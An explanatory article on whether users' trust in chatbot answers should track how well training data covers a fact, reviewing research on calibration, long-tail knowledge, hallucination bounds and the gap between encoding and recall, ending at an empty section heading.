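# Should trust in a chatbot's answers depend on how well its training data covers the topic?

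## What trust, coverage and calibration mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on a vast body of it. Many people use these chatbots to look things up. Suppose a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, and then what year a certain schoolteacher founded the choir in the user's home village. The chatbot answers both questions within seconds, giving a year each time with no sign of hesitation. A great many books, articles and web pages repeat the first fact, while the second may appear in the training data only once, in a parish newsletter, or not at all. The user has to decide how far to believe each of two equally polished answers.

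One proposal is that people should believe a chatbot more on subjects that its training text covers well, and less on obscure ones. This is hard to assess without defining the terms, because researchers use "trust" and "calibration" in several senses.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model first learns by predicting the next word. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the word that really came next becomes slightly more probable. After enormously many such adjustments the parameters hold a good deal of grammar and style, and many facts. (The unit is strictly a token, which may be a word or part of one. The probability that a model computes for each token it writes is the token probability, and users normally never see it.)

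The training text gives a model examples of fluent language but doesn't label sentences as true or false, a point central to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Spelling follows patterns, so a model can get it right even in sentences it has never seen. It can't work out someone's birthday this way, because birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares the problem to predicting pets' birthdays from their photographs, which no algorithm can do reliably because the pictures don't contain the answer. A model has either learned an arbitrary fact like this from text that states it or can only make a plausible guess.

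When a model answers a question, it has no copy of its training text to look through. Unless the chatbot runs a search or the user supplies a document, the model gives a closed-book answer, one that comes from its parameters alone. Such an answer depends on training having stored the fact in the model (encoding) and on the question bringing it out again (recall). If either fails, the model may abstain (reply that it does not know) or hallucinate (present a false statement as fact). For example, OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of the group, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different dates, all wrong.

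### What coverage can mean

Training data coverage is how often, and in how many forms, the facts behind a question appear in the text a model was trained on. Facts that rarely appear there are called long-tail facts because a graph of facts ranked by frequency shows a few with very high counts, followed by a long tail of others with counts close to one.

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of mentions, but that number depends on what is counted. One could count the documents that name the village, those that name the schoolteacher, or only those that connect the teacher, the choir and the year. The three counts may differ greatly, and only the last concerns the fact the user asked about. So a topic can have excellent coverage while a particular fact within it has almost none. For example, a question about what a world-famous general paid for his second horse is a long-tail question,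 even though many documents mention the general.

A count of mentions also doesn't measure variety of phrasing. A thousand websites may carry the same press release word for word, or a thousand people may each write about an event in their own way. The count is the same, but in the second case the fact appears in many wordings and from many angles, so a user's question may be more likely to resemble one of them.

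Coverage also depends on which language one counts, and perhaps on the language the user asks in. The choir may be well documented in Hungarian and absent from everything in English. Thin coverage may also be more awkward to handle than none. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

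Coverage also depends on date, because the training text stops somewhere. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the standing instructions that precede each conversation with its chatbot. The instructions of April 16, 2026 for the model Claude Opus 4.7 give its "reliable knowledge cutoff date" as the end of January 2026 and describe this as the date past which it cannot answer questions reliably. An election held in March 2026 could have made headlines worldwide and still be missing from the training text, so a user who judges coverage by how famous an event is now would overestimate the model's coverage of it.

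### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust in a single answer is a user's belief about how likely that answer is to be right. Reliance is using the answer in a belief or a decision, with or without checking it first. Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone who gives the choir date only an even chance of being right may still print it on a poster because the printer closes at five, while someone who is nearly sure of the date may never use it.

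The distinction predates chatbots and comes from research on automation, the machines and programs that take over part of a person's job. Its standard statement is a review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which begins with examples of two opposite mistakes. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits the machines could have brought. The field calls the first mistake misuse and the second disuse.

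Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People's beliefs about a machine affect how much they trust it, trust affects whether they intend to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also play a part, so trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Trust helps when it matches what the machine can do, and their first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

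Trust in a factual answer, as meant here, is narrower than trust in Lee and See's sense. It corresponds to the belief at the start of their chain, the part that a fact about training data could reasonably change. This narrower sense also avoids a philosophical dispute. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports some philosophers' view that trust is a relation between persons and depends on capacities such as good will, so people can rely on software, much as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. This may well be right about trust in the rich sense, but a belief that an answer has an 80% chance of being correct doesn't require good will from anybody.

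Appropriate reliance means accepting the answers that are right and rejecting or checking those that are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI systems and found three competing views of what to measure. Ten experiments followed what they call the traditional view, which looks only at whether the final decision was right given the advice. Ten followed a stricter view, under which people first decide alone and then see the advice, and only disagreements are informative. If a user already knew that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the chatbot agrees, this is appropriate reliance on the traditional view. It doesn't count on the stricter view, because the user never had to tell good advice from bad. The remaining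 two experiments asked whether the system's influence on people's decisions did them good or harm. The traditional view seems to suit someone looking up a fact, who usually has no earlier answer to compare. But the stricter view reflects a fair concern that a high score can come from luck or from users already agreeing with the advice.

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is warranted in the automation literature when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user who believes the Berlin Wall date because the sentence reads well holds a true belief for a poor reason, and the same reason would equally support the choir date.

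This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it varies across a system's parts and functions according to what each can do, and low specificity when one level of trust covers the whole system. "I trust this chatbot" expresses trust of low specificity. Basing trust on coverage would require higher specificity, because a user would trust the same chatbot more on some questions than on others.

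### Calibration and discrimination

A chatbot can help users decide whether to trust an answer if it indicates how sure it is. Its stated confidence is the certainty it expresses in its reply, as a number or in words. Researchers also treat token probabilities, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing, as signs of a model's confidence.

A useful confidence signal has two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual definition, that a fraction *p* of the predictions a model makes with confidence *p* are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration can therefore be judged only over a set of answers. Automation researchers also speak of the calibration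 of a person's trust, but for language models the word normally describes the model's confidence. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

Two models can be equally accurate but differ in calibration. In an invented example, Model A answers 100 questions with 90% confidence each time and gets 60 right, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Model B also answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, but its confidence varies. It gives 80% confidence for 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 are right. Model B is calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy in each group.

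The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models have 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible pairs. For Model A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Model B:

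- in 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs the right answer has 80% and the wrong one 40%, a win;
- in 40 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,000 pairs the two have the same figure, a tie;
- in 20 × 10 = 200 pairs the wrong answer has the higher figure, a loss.

The AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71.

Either property can occur without the other. A hypothetical Model C that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a user choose which answers to check. Model D is Model B with 15 percentage points added to every confidence figure. Its answers stay in the same order, so its AUROC is unchanged, but it is now overconfident throughout.

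| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 60 | 30 points | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on 50, 40% on 50 | 40 and 20 | none | 0.71 |
| C | 60% on all 100 | 60 | none | 0.50 |
| D | 95% on 50, 55% on 50 | 40 and 20 | 15 points | 0.71 |

The expected calibration error, the standard measure of miscalibration, is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here it equals the value in the overconfidence column.

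A user of Model B can accept the answers at 80% and check the other 50, which lets through 10 errors. A user of Model A can only accept all 100 answers, including 40 errors, or check them all.

Users also judge how likely a model's answers are to be right, and their confidence may differ from the model's. This difference is the calibration gap. If users' confidence in a set of answers averages 85% and the model's averages 60%, the gap is 25 percentage points.

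### The proposal

Trust tracks coverage if it rises and falls with coverage. The proposal that users' trust should track coverage is worth adopting only if coverage predicts whether an answer is correct and users can estimate coverage well enough to act on it.

Coverage, like any other signal, should affect trust only if it helps predict accuracy. Lee and See distinguish between trust based on performance (what a machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Coverage is information about process. A user who has never checked the chatbot's answers about village choirs can still reason that a model which learns facts from text will tend to lack facts that few texts contain. This inference is useful when there is no track record, but measurement is needed to show how strongly accuracy depends on coverage.

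The second condition matters as much as the first. Suppose, using Model B's numbers, that half of a user's questions concern well-covered facts, on which the model is right 80% of the time, and half concern long-tail facts, on which it is right 40% of the time. If the user can tell the two kinds apart perfectly, the two groups of answers differ in accuracy by 40 points. If the user sorts only a fraction *q* of each kind correctly, the difference is 40 × (2*q* − 1) points. When *q* is three-quarters, the groups are 70% and 50% accurate, and the AUROC of the user's sorting falls from 0.71 to about 0.60. When *q* is one-half, both groups are 60% accurate and the user learns nothing from coverage, even though it predicts correctness just as well as before.

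Meeting both conditions would still not guarantee good judgement. Someone who gives well-covered answers a 95% chance of being correct and others 75% is matching trust to coverage, but may still trust both too much. Coverage might also predict correctness while adding no information beyond the confidence figure that the chatbot already displays.

A version of the proposal has been in use. An older edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* contains the instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, models of 2024 and early 2025. Claude was told to end its reply with a reminder that it might hallucinate if the question was about something very obscure, the kind of information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". The 3.7 version extended this to very recent events. The instructions for the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, do not include the line. The warning required the model,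 rather than the user, to estimate coverage, but the model could not look up how often a topic appeared in its training data either. According to the 3.7 instructions, Claude has no particular access to that data.

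## How often a fact appears in the training data, and how often the model gets it right

For a time, Anthropic had Claude warn users when a question concerned something that appears only once or twice on the internet. The warning makes sense only if models are less accurate about facts that appear less often in their training data, and the way models learn gives some reason to expect this. Training adjusts a model's parameters many times for a common fact but only a few times for a rare one. Later adjustments for more common material can also overwrite those few, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). To measure how strongly accuracy depends on coverage, researchers have to count how often a fact appears in hundreds of gigabytes of text.

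### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured coverage by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Such documents, which they called relevant, often also state the connection between the two.

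1. They ran an entity linker, a program that finds the names of people, places and things in a text and gives each one an identifier, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections. This took about three weeks on a 128-core machine and produced a list, for each entity, of the documents that mention it.
2. They ran the linker on two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and picked one entity from each question (Dante) and one from its answer (Florence).
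3. They counted the documents that appear on both entities' lists. If there were none they dropped the question, since the linker had probably made a mistake.
4. They put the questions to language models closed-book, grouped them by count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and plotted the accuracy of each group.

This works only for models whose training text is public. The two main families were BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience, with up to 176 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, from the research group EleutherAI, with up to 20 billion. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% for those with about 10,000. The other models showed the same tendency on both sets of questions. Accuracy also increased with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM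 model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. All these models date from 2022 or earlier and are far weaker than current chatbots.

The count of relevant documents is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful. Such noise normally weakens a correlation rather than creating one, so it isn't a strong reason to doubt the result.

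A more serious worry is that the count might only measure how famous the subject is. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention the question's entity and those that mention the answer's entity, whether or not the two appear together. Both counts correlate with accuracy over the whole set of questions, but neither does among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on text that connects the two entities than on how famous they are.

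Human raters who had the source text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder.

### Removing the documents

None of this proves that the documents cause the right answers. To test that, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. They trained a second model on what was left. It did significantly worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model already did poorly on them.

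This is good evidence that the documents matter. But the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, so part of the drop may come from the shorter training. The experiment also compares all the documents with none, so it doesn't show what happens to accuracy when the number of documents falls from 1,000 to 100, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

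Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, made the count more complete by including indirect mentions that a search for names misses, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They traced these mentions through all of English Wikipedia, then trained 12 small models on that text alone, the largest with 1 billion parameters. On questions about entities of varying popularity, these models reached 7.4% accuracy overall, but 66% where the subject and the answer often appear together. Four other small open models scored between 8.7% and 14.9% overall, and between 66% and 74% on the frequent pairs. Models of this size therefore answer few questions well except those about frequent facts. Larger models depend less on repetition.

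### Popular and obscure subjects

Researchers who can't see a model's training text usually use a subject's popularity as a stand-in for coverage. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) tests models this way with 18,171 questions on films, books, academic research and general knowledge. The team ranked entities by measures such as a film's number of votes on the website IMDb, then split the ranking into a head (most popular), torso and tail (least popular), each with a third of the total popularity. The tail contains over 99.9% of the films. They gave 16 models an equal number of questions on each group and told them to reply "unsure" when not confident.

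The table shows the results for GPT-4, the most accurate of the 16, and for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Group | Right | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 63% |
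| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 29% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 14% |

GPT-4's accuracy halves between head and tail, but among the questions it answered the drop is only nine points, because it abstained much more often on obscure subjects. A user has to decide only whether to trust answers the model gives, so the smaller drop is what matters for the proposal. Knowing only which group each question belonged to would separate GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.53, barely above chance. For Llama 2, which abstained about equally often on all three groups, the figure is about 0.62. So thinking about coverage helps a user more when the model is bad at abstaining from questions it would get wrong.

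The models also got many questions about popular subjects wrong, perhaps because even famous subjects have facts that are rarely mentioned. GPT-4 answered only 46% of questions correctly in the most popular tenth of the head questions. Its accuracy on head entities was 59.3% for films but 15.8% for academic research, where even the leading names are obscure by general standards. These results are for 2023 models and don't measure the accuracy of current ones.

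### Why rare facts should produce errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even an ideal learner trained on error-free text would get some rare facts wrong. If so, more efficient learning would not fully remove the problem.

Their argument starts from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone has collected statements at random from everything people write and wants to know how likely the next one is to be new. They can take one statement out of the collection and treat it as the next one. It is new only if it appeared once, because otherwise a copy remains. So the share of the collection made up of statements that appear once estimates the chance that the next statement will be new.

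Suppose that a model learns from this collection. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in natural text. This differs from the usual sense of calibration, which concerns how confident a model is in its answers. If a fifth of natural statements are new, a calibrated model must also generate new statements roughly a fifth of the time. Their example is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. No rule separates the true posts of this kind from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all the new posts the model generates will be hallucinations.

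In the simplest version of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The third term is tiny when there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and the last term shrinks as the training set grows. The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one such statement, that all of these statements are true, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that statements missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true.

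In 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with two of Kalai's colleagues at OpenAI, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate *s* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, then, again with a probability of at least 99%,

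error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.5%. With 100 million training examples, the third is about 1.5%. Subtracting both from 20% gives a minimum hallucination rate of about 18%, less *δ*.

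A model could memorise every birthday that appears only once in its training data and still satisfy the bound, because the bound uses the number of those birthdays only to estimate how many the data left out. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up, so Einstein's birthday counts for far more than a schoolteacher's. The theorem therefore doesn't show how accurate a model is on a fact that appears once, or ten times, and it doesn't explain the rising curve that Kandpal and colleagues found. It supports a weaker claim, that a base model will make many errors on a type of fact if many facts of that type appear only once.

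Two assumptions limit the bound further. First, the facts must be arbitrary, meaning that each answer is independent of all the others, so the bound doesn't cover spelling or arithmetic. Second, *δ* must be small. This is a fair assumption for a base model, which has only learned to predict text, because training would tend to make any simple rescaling of its probabilities that improved its predictions. Companies then train their chatbots further, which can break the assumption. A chatbot that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though OpenAI also argues that the way tests are usually scored discourages such answers.

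### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier theorem by controlling how many facts appear only once in the training data, which they call monofacts. They first trained bigram models, simple programs that predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Some records appeared many times and others once. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The monofact rate alone would suggest a rise twice as steep, but the theorem's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

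They then fine-tuned (trained further) four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when the training data contained fewer monofacts.

The theorem also implies that a model could hallucinate less by being less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, hallucinations fell by about 40%. Its error rate on direct questions stayed roughly level, whereas ordinary training would have kept lowering it. But in GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8% to 10%.

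The experiments confirm the direction of the effect in small models and artificial data. They also measure the hallucination rate as the share of false statements in text that the model generates freely, which can differ a good deal from its error rate on questions. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the study for the journal that published it in February 2026.

### Specialist fields and recent models

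The fullest recent evidence comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the references exist. A score between 0 and 1 combines the references' accuracy and relevance. They estimated how well the training data covers each topic from the number of works on it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

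Their explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has independent dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. Frequent mention strengthens a concept's signal, and a larger network has less interference. This suggested the formula

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They fitted it to 16 models from four open families. Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency adds another 18%. For the best-covered and worst-covered topics, the fitted curve gives:

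| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters and the highest score in the study, got 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, but each score is based on about ten references. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between this model's scores and topic frequency was only 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute the low correlation to a ceiling effect, since the model did well on nearly every topic. If they are right, coverage matters for the strongest models mainly on topics that the training data barely covers.

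The citation counts of the real papers that models produced fit the same pattern. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Larger models can recall less-cited papers. Kalai and Vempala had expected references to appear more than once in training data, in which case their bound gives no reason for models to invent them. They named limited capacity as another possible cause, and the effect of size is consistent with that.

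The study is limited because it is observational, covers only references in English and uses a catalogue in place of the actual training text. One of its authors co-founded the checking service, although in 301 human ratings the service never marked a fake reference as real. The prompt also required ten references and no commentary, which gave the model little opportunity to abstain.

Two studies have estimated how large a model would need to be to close the gap. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier extended their own trend to estimate that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, some 20,000 times as many, to match people on rare questions. The tasks differ, but such a large difference between the estimates is a reason not to rely on either extrapolation.

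*Beyond Questions* (2026) is less favourable to the proposal. It compared what three models state about entities in three popularity groups, measured by the number of entries in the database Wikidata. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the known facts in each of the two less popular groups and 47% in the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% in the least popular group to 64% and then 62%. Someone who trusted GPT-5.4 more on famous subjects would therefore have been adjusting in the wrong direction. Perhaps it says more about famous entities, including more obscure details. The share of correct statements rose from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2 and hardly changed for Llama 4 Scout.

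A model can get a rare fact wrong even when it has stored that fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that in 10 of 13 models, the gap between popular and rare facts was larger in recall than in encoding.

Models' weakness on rare facts has practical consequences in law and medicine. Badhe and colleagues write that models that do well on bar exam questions frequently hallucinate about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. They also cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt described the relevant signs, so missing facts alone can't explain the failure.

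### Languages

The accuracy figures so far come from English questions or English text, so they may not hold for other languages. Badhe and colleagues report that performance drops sharply in languages with little training text, with severe losses in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. The shortage of text is only part of the cause, because the programs that split text into tokens also work best on English. They break words in many other languages into long strings of fragments, which makes those languages harder to learn from. Models also do worse when messages in Indian languages are typed in Latin letters instead of their native scripts, even when the models seem to interpret the request correctly.

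Accuracy also varies with the region a question is about. Models rank American holidays accurately but do substantially worse on culturally important events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. An answer may therefore deserve extra caution because of the question's language, as with a question in Amharic about the Berlin Wall, or because of its subject, as with a question in English about an Ethiopian village festival.

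### How much coverage says about a single answer

Averages over hundreds of questions can make the link between document count and accuracy look stronger than it is for any one answer. Suppose that half of a user's questions have about 10 relevant documents in the training data and half have about 10,000, and that the model matches BLOOM's accuracy, 25% on the first group and 55% on the second. A user who judged each answer only by which group the question belonged to would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.66.

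Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of training text behind RedPajama, a family of open models, and counted how often short runs of words from each question occur in it. On general factual questions, these counts detected wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6, and token probabilities did better. Adding the counts to token probabilities raised the accuracy of a simple error detector from 77% to 78% on TriviaQA and from 59% to 73% on a version of Natural Questions, though results on the second varied a lot between runs. The models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and word counts are a crude measure of coverage. A search for "for the Communist" finds every passage with those words, whether or not it says who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*.

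Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't count how often a fact appears in the training text, because that text isn't public. But when Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five text collections, the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. How often Wikipedia or the open web mentions a fact is therefore probably a fair guide to how well the training text covers it.

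## Why models get well-covered facts wrong

Good coverage makes a right answer more likely, but models still get well-covered facts wrong. Sometimes a model has stored the fact but fails to produce it. Other times, its training text repeats a common mistake or mostly gives one side of a disagreement.

### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

A model may get a fact wrong because it didn't store the fact in training or because the question's wording didn't trigger recall, and the wrong answer looks the same either way. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) separated the two cases by looking for facts that a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise (mathematics), but when they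 asked for his professional field, its answer was that this was not clear. Unless the correct answer was a lucky guess, the model had stored the fact.

They also checked which word ranked highest at each of the model's 32 successive processing layers. When the model answered correctly, the right word had ranked first in the intermediate layers about 78% of the time. When it answered wrongly, this happened only 31% of the time, so in most failures the stored fact never ranked first. A subject's popularity seemed to matter little, since having fewer Wikipedia views was only weakly associated with more failures.

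Llama 2 is now an old model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, from Google Research and the Technion, covers 13 more recent ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and tests encoding and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact connects two things that a Wikipedia passage mentions. One passage is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The tests for this fact were:

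| Test | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, by completion | The passage up to the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding, by question | The same passage, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Recall, direct | A question that names the band and asks for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Recall, reverse | A question that names the bassist and asks for the band | Love and Money |

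The direct and reverse questions each come in two wordings, so there are four recall questions. The researchers collected eight answers to every question, and a model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. They counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either encoding test, and as recalled only if it passed all four recall questions.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25–33% of them (26–34% in the paper's results section) when they had to answer at once, and still failed to recall 11–12% with thinking, when they wrote out intermediate text before answering. Smaller models more often lack the fact altogether. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, and recall failures made up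 a growing share of the remaining errors.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as recalled only after four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each recall question would pass all four only 75% of the time. The 25–33% figure therefore overstates how often a user who asks one question would get a wrong answer. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

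The encoding tests may also be too easy. The passage before the missing name is typically about 100 words long, which could help a model guess a name it hasn't stored. The researchers excluded facts that seemed guessable and didn't allow thinking in these tests, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Rarity still matters in the strongest models, but mostly because it makes facts harder to recall. The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro they found:

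| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled without thinking, of those encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Recalled with thinking, of those encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that, without thinking, the model recalled about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, it would still have recalled only 63% of them. So users have good reason to trust answers about rare facts less, even though the model has usually stored those facts. The researchers expect a more direct measure of coverage than page views to show a larger effect.

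The direction of a question also affects recall. Earlier research found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when asked in the reverse direction. Coverage can't explain this, because the same documents support both questions. Counting the pages that mention Bobby Paterson and Love and Money together, for example, wouldn't show a user that one question is harder than the other.

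When the researchers offered four possible answers instead, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. The researchers conclude that models store the connection in both directions but have trouble producing it in one. This is plausible, although the options may have made some reverse questions easier. In the Love and Money example, one wrong option is Friends Again, a band that the question rules out.

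Rewording questions did not significantly change the overall pass rate in any of 104 comparisons, which seems to conflict with what Jiang and colleagues found. But a new wording could help with some facts and hurt with others without changing the overall rate. Newer models may also handle unfamiliar wording better.

### What thinking adds

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This difference is the best evidence that many of the facts the models couldn't recall directly were encoded, because lucky guesses in the encoding tests wouldn't make a fact easier to recover by thinking.

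The researchers believe thinking helps mostly because the intermediate text brings up related material, which makes the stored fact easier to produce. Two other explanations fit less well. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance, but the models trained to think became more consistent with thinking, which rules this out as the main explanation. The Gemma 3 models, which had no special training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent. Thinking might also let a model deduce the answer from other facts, though questions like the one about Bobby Paterson leave little to deduce.

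Thinking before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points, almost to the level it reached on popular facts without thinking. So whether a chatbot thinks before it answers may matter to a user about as much as whether the fact is obscure.

Thinking can also introduce mistakes. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, confirm that thinking brings out facts that models otherwise can't reach, but they also found that a false statement in the intermediate text makes a false final answer more likely. They improved accuracy by favouring attempts whose intermediate statements contained no hallucinations. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four models with and without an added instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they don't by default reason in the way that best brings out stored facts.

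The encoding figures come from a favourable sample. The Google and Technion team chose facts that they expected models to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. They took the facts from Wikipedia, which companies probably prioritise when they assemble training data, and dropped any for which a web search turned up several possible answers. Even the rare facts in the study appear in an encyclopedia, so failure to encode may still be the main problem for more obscure facts, such as the founding date of a village choir.

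### Coverage as a warning signal

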